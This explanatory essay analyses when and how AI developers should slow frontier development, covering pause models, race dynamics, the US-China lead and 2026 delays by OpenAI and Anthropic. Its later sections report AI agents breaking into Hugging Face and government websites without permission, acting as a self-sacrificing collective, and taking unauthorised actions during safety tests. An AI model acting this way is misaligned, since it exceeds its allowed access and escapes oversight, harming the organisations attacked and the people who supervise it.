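Gan's main policy, learn-then-replay, puts the whole delay at the beginning. The developer devotes all its compute to safety research for up to a year, then resumes development. It reaches each level of capability later than it would have at full speed, by exactly the length of the pause.

The developer can do this with far less of its compute than before. Compute doubles every six months, so after a year the developer has four times as much. Capability research used to take half of the compute, and a quarter of that share now provides the same number of chips:

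50% ÷ 4 = 12.5%, or one eighth

The same one-eighth share of compute is enough at every later stage, since total compute keeps growing at the same rate. The other seven eighths can go to safety research or to serving customers.

If safety research gets all the compute, as in the plan that leaves customers without service for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2 percent at Gan's estimated yield. A milder plan spends seven and a half months learning, then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. The probability of catastrophe is then 8 percent. Customers lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years, but about half of the value over the first two.

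### How a pause can store up progress

A common objection to pausing also rests on growing compute. An overhang builds up when chips and known methods accumulate but nobody uses them to build stronger models. When the pause ends, developers can use them all at once. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. Progress might become explosive, leaving people no chance to get used to AI systems of intermediate strength. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, which would make them impossible to govern.

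Growing compute makes delays shrink. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, halving capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute extends the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1. If the developer moved at half speed, it would need 36 months. But research has diminishing returns, so half the compute still gives 71 percent of the speed, which brings the time down to 25.5 months. The slower developer also reaches each level at a later date, when it owns more chips, and this brings the time down to 22.1. The general formula, where x is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, is

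T = 12 × log₂[1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)]

A complete pause also delays the end of the takeoff period by less than the length of the pause. Suppose the developer does no capability research for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual 50 percent. By Gan's equations, the takeoff period ends after 23.2 months instead of 18, a delay of only about five months. Once research resumes, development takes 11.2 months, and the developer crosses the dangerous upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

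Because of this catching up, even a 12-month pause in which people learn nothing lowers the risk in Gan's model, provided it starts before month 12.8. The result might not hold if faster steps are more dangerous, for instance because people have less time to test each model.

Under learn-then-replay, the developer never returns to its old research share, so the extra chips go to safety research instead of causing a sudden jump in capability. The harm from an overhang therefore depends partly on how the restraint ends. If a one-year ban expires, developers can use a year's growth in chips however they like, but the gradual schedule can continue if a limit on capability research replaces the ban.

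Such a limit would have to last for the whole takeoff period, and it would not stop researchers from saving up methods during the pause. If they thought of better algorithms in that time, the developer would then progress faster than planned, even with an eighth of the compute. Gan's model leaves this out, because in it research gets more productive only when the AI models improve.

### The argument for starting early

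Some people argue against waiting at all because of the danger of an overhang. Altman made this argument in a February 2023 essay for OpenAI about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. A forum discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, quotes the essay's main passages. Altman thought it was safest to reach AGI soon and then move slowly to more powerful systems, a transition he called takeoff. He argued that starting early would leave less unused compute, which would make a slow takeoff more likely, and would make it easier for companies to coordinate. He also wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

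Two outsiders who did not fully accept this argument filled in its steps later in 2023, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They grant that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but a long wait may make a slow takeoff less likely. Chips might suddenly get better or more plentiful, and a moratorium on large training runs would leave compute unused. More companies and countries might also join the race, some less cautious than the few Western companies then in the lead.

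The argument also depends on a month of slowdown being worth more during takeoff than before it. The outsiders suggest it might be, because researchers could then experiment on powerful systems, regulators usually respond to things that have already happened, and each generation of models could help align the next.

One commenter on their post guesses that a six-month pause now would shorten later development by three months, because chips would keep improving while work on algorithms stopped. That pause would gain time overall, but it would do more harm than good if a later month is worth more than twice as much as an earlier one. Gan's year-long pause adds 12 months at the start and removes 6.8 months from later development, so its break-even ratio is similar, at about 1.8. Another commenter thinks that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as earlier time,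 which would make both pauses harmful on balance. These are guesses, and the answer depends almost entirely on them.

A company also cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. As another commenter objects, the speed depends mostly on the technology, and what the company chooses is whether to accelerate now. Lovely argues in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that Altman's plans to expand the supply of chips work against the aim of avoiding an overhang. In a later comment on the forum version, Lovely adds that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. New chips do not create an overhang if developers use them immediately. But the faster compute grows, the more quickly a developer can undo any later slowdown.

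By 2026, AGI seemed close. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that Altman, in a public conversation in New Delhi that February, described progress as faster than he had anticipated. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". In November he called for limits on superintelligence.

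The acceleration does not refute the 2023 argument, because a later start might have led to an even faster takeoff. But a gradual takeoff was the main reason given for starting early, and the argument's leading advocate now expects takeoff to be less gradual. If time is most valuable during takeoff, and AI systems are already speeding up work on their successors, then that period has begun or is about to. Anyone who accepted a shorter wait in 2023 in exchange for more time during takeoff therefore has reason to support slowing down now. Altman expected in his 2023 essay that developers would need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures".

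### Do safety methods carry over to the next model?

Developers could gather evidence about when to slow down by checking whether safety methods keep working on new models. If they do, the case for an early slowdown is stronger. If researchers have to reinvent them for every generation, it makes more sense to wait or to spread the delay over many models. A short waiting period after each new model could spread the delay, as could OpenAI's proposal, which Constantin describes, to require enough safeguards before each capability threshold. Evidence that stronger models greatly speed up safety research would favour a later slowdown. Serious incidents during training or testing would favour an earlier one, since they would show that models can be dangerous before deployment.

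Researchers could measure how well methods carry over by settling on a set of them for one AI model, applying them unchanged to its successor and checking how much protection remains. Improving the methods along the way would hide how much the old ones had faded. Repeating the test over several generations would give a rough estimate of the fading rate in Gan's model, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that tests can detect.

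The evidence is mixed. Some early work lost relevance because the technology changed. The 2023 post quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who recalled that training agents from scratch in games had once seemed to be the path to AGI. Such agents would have had little knowledge of human values. Language models already contain a lot of it, which Leike thought made alignment easier. A change of design can therefore make old safety work less useful while also making the remaining problem smaller.

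Training from human feedback has lasted better, and developers have kept using it on models much stronger than the first ones they trained this way. But a method can stay in use while protecting people less, for example if stronger models get better at exploiting flaws in the grading.

Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors comes closer to a direct test, since its success on small models did not carry over cleanly to larger ones. The experiment covered only one research problem and compared models of different sizes rather than successive generations. Still, it is a reason to be wary of relying on methods that researchers have tried only on weaker models.

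These cases suggest that safety knowledge fades to some extent. In Gan's scenario, losing half of it moves the best time to start slowing down by only two months, unless safety research also becomes much more productive. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes before it is useful, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. This political risk is a reason to wait until researchers have something worth studying, which Amodei believes they now do. Saving the whole delay until just before deployment would be reasonable only if the developer could keep the finished system harmless during the delay.

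## Does competition leave a careful developer any room?

Competition may prevent a developer from slowing down, whatever the best time to do so, even when all its rivals would like a slower race. Economists and philosophers have modelled how this happens, and they disagree about how much one careful developer can do about it.

### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the simplest models, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

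A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and there the cut only makes disaster likelier, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

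s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance. If two teams both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, without the disasters. But if only one of them chose full safety, it would win one race in eight.

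More knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where capability matters more (μ = 2).

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

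A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. If it took more care, the second team would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 therefore leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

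There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also reacted to their opponent's last move, which Armstrong's teams can't do because they choose once and then find out who won.

### Why companies race towards something they fear

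*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents another model, in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises existential risk. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that gets there.

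An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI brings its builder a benefit of 8 but exposes every company, whoever builds it, to an expected loss of 10 from catastrophe. The winner ends up at −2, so each company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while a rival builds it ends up at −10. Because staying out gives no protection from the catastrophe, the risk doesn't discourage any company from entering.

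The economists suggest, in a Harris School of Public Policy account of their work (2026), that the pressure to keep up helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions. A rule for everyone would free each company from that pressure. The same reasoning may apply to governments. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from the observation that standard investment theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, yet the United States and China are accelerating.

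The effect of extra resources on risk also depends on the critical number. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, they can also lower the risk because each company can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limits on chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

### The price of one month's delay

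Gan models the race numerically, using the same takeoff scenario as before. Three companies each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research and devote 5 percent to safety. If humanity survives the takeoff period, each company keeps its existing business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as any one of those businesses. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

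Consider one company that is deciding whether to take another month. Waiting costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because money later is worth less than money now. Falling a month behind its rivals costs another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75. In return, only its own third of the industry's hazard falls. If a month's delay by everyone would reduce the cumulative hazard by V, one company's delay reduces it by V/3. The company therefore waits only if V is at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. In general, the condition is

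V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

If a rule makes all three companies wait a month together, no company's odds change and the whole hazard falls. Each company then loses only 0.25 percent by waiting, so all three should accept the delay whenever V is at least 0.25 percent. A company racing the others would need the month to provide 33 times as much safety before accepting it.

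| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
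| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Competition for the prize and disregard for the other companies' losses reinforce each other, so the estimate of how much each contributes to the risk depends on which is removed first. If Gan first removes the prize's reward for speed, 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan first makes each company count all the damage its research might do to the industry, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the reward for speed then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

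Forcing companies to spend more on safety while they race lowers the risk of catastrophe, but they give up part of that gain by going faster, because safer research makes speed less risky for each of them. If every company has to give safety 25 percent of its compute, racing companies raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the compute left, and stop serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1 percent.

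### What one company achieves alone

Suppose one of Gan's three companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level set by the common rule, and the other two respond as they like. The other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

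Most of that improvement comes from the careful company's own third of the hazard. If the other two hadn't responded, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. By Gan's formulas, the careful company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1 percent. Milder restraint also lowers the risk, to 68 percent if one company cuts its research to 10 percent and to 52 percent if all three do.

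When one company slows down slightly, its rivals' odds of winning improve, which changes how much they gain from another month's lead. They slow down too if the prize is very large compared with a company's ordinary business, and speed up if it is smaller. The prize in Gan's main example is exactly at the boundary between these two cases, so a small slowdown by one company doesn't change its rivals' behaviour.

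A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described by the Harris School of Public Policy, gives a more hopeful result. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Restraint also spreads in Gan's example, but only weakly, and the company that goes first loses a lot and would gain by breaking its promise. A commitment that others can rely on is worth much more than an announcement, but it is harder to make.

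### If everyone published everything

Gan also finds that the race would end if every company published its capability findings immediately. All of them would work from the same knowledge and reach each level together, so speed would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. A company that did more research would bring everyone's arrival forward slightly and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each company would therefore face the same trade-off as the whole industry, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

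This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams take more risks the more they know, because the teams learn different things. In Gan's case, a weak team receives the leader's methods. Armstrong's teams learn only how strong the others are, so a weak team that finds out it is behind can still catch up only by taking risks.

Complete and immediate publication would be hard to arrange. A company that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, and one that did some research in secret could still win. Published methods would also reach criminals and foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out. Since Gan counts only the danger of AI systems escaping control, the model can't be used to weigh the benefit of ending the race against the harm people might do with the published methods.

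### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's model assumes the 18-month race rather than deriving it. Gan sets κ, the value of a head start, so that racing companies choose the scenario's 50 percent research share. Nobody has measured κ or the size of the prize. The model does show that impatience and disregard for other companies' losses aren't enough to explain the assumed speed. Together they would justify refusing a month of delay only if it removed no more than 0.75 percent of the hazard, and at racing speed a month of delay removes 8.3 percent.

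If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies choose 50 percent. The same total danger is packed into fewer months, so each month spent with a given model is more dangerous, and moving past it quickly avoids more risk. In a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as it could. If κ keeps its original value, all three companies go as fast as they can and finish in seven months, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The assumed research share no longer holds in a short takeoff, and the race gets faster. A takeoff this short is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months.

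Gan also recalculates the race with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule lowers this to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Competition for the prize then accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, so most of it comes from companies ignoring the danger they create for each other. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, the calibration fails again, because impatience and disregard for that danger are enough to push companies beyond 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan's main example is of little use to someone who believes those figures, although they are not estimates for a full-speed race.

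Two other assumptions matter a great deal. One is that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because top-expert AI under human control can help align its successors. If companies instead kept using the final models indefinitely while safety research continued, then by Gan's equations catastrophe would be almost certain after a race and about 14 percent likely under the common rule. Dropping the assumption therefore makes both outcomes worse and strengthens the case for the rule.

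The other assumption is that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever companies do. Over 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold, even though companies would use hardly any of it for capability research. It isn't clear that investors would pay for that. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, and a 69-month takeoff would encourage them to compete.

### When competitors can answer each other

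In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk, which may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

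Each unit of a company's own progress raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller proportion β. Racing adds 1 − g more progress per unit of time than keeping level with the threshold. This gives two limits for the hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), each company does better in a race than with both keeping to the threshold, so they race.
- Above (1 − g)α, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both is unstable. Both can keep to the threshold.
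- Between the two, either outcome can last.

In the middle range, which runs from 0.5 to 1 if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, both companies would be better off keeping to the threshold. But a company that holds back while its rival races regardless gives up the full α, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it races too. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which a slightly stronger company pauses at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps to the threshold too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival races on, the careful company has lost about 1.5 percent of its expected profit compared with racing from the start.

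So greater danger can make companies act more safely, provided they recognise it. Faster safety research also helps, because a company gives up less by waiting for it, but it never completely rules out racing. The worrying case is a leader already far above the threshold. Safety research would take so long to catch up, with a dangerous model in use meanwhile, that the leader prefers to race and keep its lead.

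Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A company that can develop a model internally for several months before anyone sees it can abandon restraint and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten this delay. Knowing more about rivals reduces the danger here, unlike in Armstrong's race, because companies can respond to what they learn by speeding up or continuing to hold back. Real developers are closer to this situation, since they release models every few months and watch each other closely. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge would not hold is therefore too strong. Although a pledge may not hold among companies that choose only once, it might hold among companies that can see a breach quickly and respond to it.

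The hopeful result also has weak points. It assumes that there are only two companies, that safety progresses at the same speed however little they spend on it, and that both know exactly where the threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about whether they have already passed it. It also assumes that the companies care only about profit, so a race that suits both of them may still be terrible for everyone else.

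### How long is the lead?

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead, in line with Bostrom's estimate of a few months at most. In Gan's contest, it would have about a 39 percent chance of the prize against two level rivals, so giving up the lead would cost it only about five percentage points. But if it alone spent those three months on a pause at the start of the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 72 percent, since its rivals still carry two thirds of the hazard. (The fall would be larger if it shared what it learned and they used it.)

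The leading country has more time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China in AI capability by about four to eight months. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying the behaviour of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind.

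Gan's equations give a rough idea of the value of those months if all three American companies pause together at the start, safety research continues at its usual level, and compute does not grow during the pause.

| Length of the shared pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 4 months | 63% |
| 8 months | 51% |
| 12 months | 40% |

A year is also about the low end of the extra time Amodei wants, and much less than the 51 months Gan's common rule would add.

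The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's computing power was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

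*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, growing 14-fold takes about 27 months, so by this measure China's largest sites are more than two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, which means it would grow more slowly than the world's AI compute. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

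A two-year advantage in chips gives only four to eight months of lead, partly because of copying and partly because American compute is spread over many companies and uses. The AI Futures Project's earlier analysis, *Why America wins*, put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at only about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent, and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. A country that concentrated its chips in one project could do better than its total suggests. The comparison of single data centres is therefore a poor guide to how long the United States could pause. It is more useful for judging how hard China would find it to pull ahead after catching up.

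The length of the lead also depends on how the leader uses it. If China would need twelve months to close a gap of four to eight months, it would be moving at one to two thirds of its present relative pace. This bears on the disagreement between Häggström and Alexander about whether stopping slows down anyone else. A halt by all American companies probably would slow China, but a halt by only one would do much less because Chinese developers could still learn from the others.

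### Must a careful developer stay ahead?

Some people conclude from this that the careful side has to win. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI development because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it, and that democracies' large advantage in compute makes this achievable. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead to gain negotiating leverage and more time to manage risks. Armstrong's formula gives the idea some support, since the strongest team can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

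But teams in that model get their capability by luck, so the strongest team never has to sacrifice safety to get ahead. Real companies gain a lead by spending money and chips that could have gone to safety research. A lead from rivals slowing down, or from better protection against theft, doesn't have this drawback. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet keep their models safe from foreign governments, so China might get hold of a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

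Critics object that the argument also drives the race. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that those who think racing is in a powerful country's own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains and neglect the alternatives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. China may also not be running the race that Americans imagine. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as aiming to use AI throughout the economy rather than to reach AGI, though that could change if AGI began to look decisive.

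The usual justification for racing, as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sums it up, is that if we don't build it, they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual halt. But the best choice can also depend on how high the hazard is. If it is low enough, racing suits both sides, and if it is high enough, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that races. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, racing is the best answer only to a rival that races. Expectations then decide the outcome, so a leader who insists that the other side will never slow down makes the race more likely. Since nobody knows the hazard, anyone who uses this justification for racing should at least say which of these situations they think they are in.

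Developers should also say when they would use their lead. A company that stays three months ahead but never slows down has gained no safety from its lead, whatever it intended. Under Alexander's fallback plan, a developer would use its lead at the last moment. With only three months for the upper half of Gan's capability range, that developer would need to know, to within a few weeks, how far its rivals had got with models they had not yet released.

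## Have developers slowed down when it cost them something?

In Gan's model of the race, a company won't delay by even a month unless the delay greatly improves safety. In 2026, two leading developers each delayed by several weeks. If they chose to delay and lost something by it, then developers can take some care even while competing. But companies also hold models back because they are short of chips, because a training run went badly, or because a government asks them to. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A delay requested by the government is little evidence of what OpenAI would choose on its own.

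### OpenAI's pause in August

In the July 2026 breakout, OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for researchers to share. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident helped persuade him that developers should slow down.

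Other developers had similar, milder incidents. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during its own safety tests that month, 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute said the newest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

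On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company's safety rules had committed it to pausing development at that level. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

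OpenAI had financial reasons to avoid falling behind. Its revenue had grown by 18 percent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. The new monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much compute as running the models it monitors.

Still, the pause did little to hold back OpenAI's products. Researchers used most of the freed chips for other experiments, and Altman said a new model was still coming soon, though later releases would be delayed. By 11 September GPT-6 Astra was on the market. It was so popular that OpenAI, to save compute, stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

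Outsiders had little way to check any of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. But 刘 describes online critics who asked what evidence would show outsiders that the work was finished. Some suspected that "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for disappointing training runs.

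Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It made this claim even though it had disclosed three break-ins the month before.

### The halt in September and the shelved model

In September OpenAI went further and stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The promise gave no date and left OpenAI to judge when it had met the condition.

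A week later, on 28 September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

This is OpenAI's most convincing delay, because the fault was closely tied to something customers pay for, which would have made it tempting to release the model anyway. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it may also keep trying to get past a safeguard. The Wall Street Journal reported the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes a publicity stunt somewhat less likely.

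The delay also had some political value. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies faced pressure over the misuse of their models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and the company released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore set back its product line by less than two months.

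At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Altman also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Amodei published his call for pacing at about the same time, but by the end of November their companies were still proposing limits and had not begun to observe a common one.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic was the next to delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also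 paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic also moved staff to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already left model-building teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because they put people to work on safety both during the delay and after it.

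Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But METR, after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, even if Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress, it would still achieve about 1.8 times as much in a year as at its old pace (2 × 46/52).

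The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, when it had been on the stock market for only 11 days. In the online scenario *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, Anthropic instead loses perhaps $2 billion of its value each day of a delay. But there it stops because its tests show that a model is dangerous, which is a worse reason from an investor's point of view. The delay may not explain the real rise, because rumours of a major codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic were also circulating that weekend. Still, the episode weakens the excuse that shareholders would never tolerate a pause.

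In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks how anyone could tell this delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the time on their later training. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, who may be able to find out whether the pause is real.

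Within hours, OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence. Landymore notes that Altman pointed to OpenAI's September halt, but Altman did not announce a matching delay in his statement.

### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Anthropic's other new measure is the 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones. The wait is meant to keep a model with undiscovered faults from helping to build its successor. During those 14 days, Anthropic has to do this research without its most capable model, while rivals can use theirs immediately.

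Amodei proposes that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Over several generations, Häggström's six waits of 14 days came to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would come to between 12 and 18 months. If each day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, legally required waits could therefore produce roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but the voluntary 14-day waits could not.

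The shorter wait is defensible, because a company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited none might lose its whole lead with a single model. But the trial mainly shows that Anthropic can follow the procedure. It is little evidence of whether the company would accept losing ground to rivals to follow the rule it recommends.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its power to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on, the world may end up less safe.

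According to *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, the revised policy still calls for delay in some cases. A company with a lead must hold back development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead. The policy would therefore require a delay of at most two months from a company with a two-month lead, and no delay from a company with no lead, however dangerous its model was.

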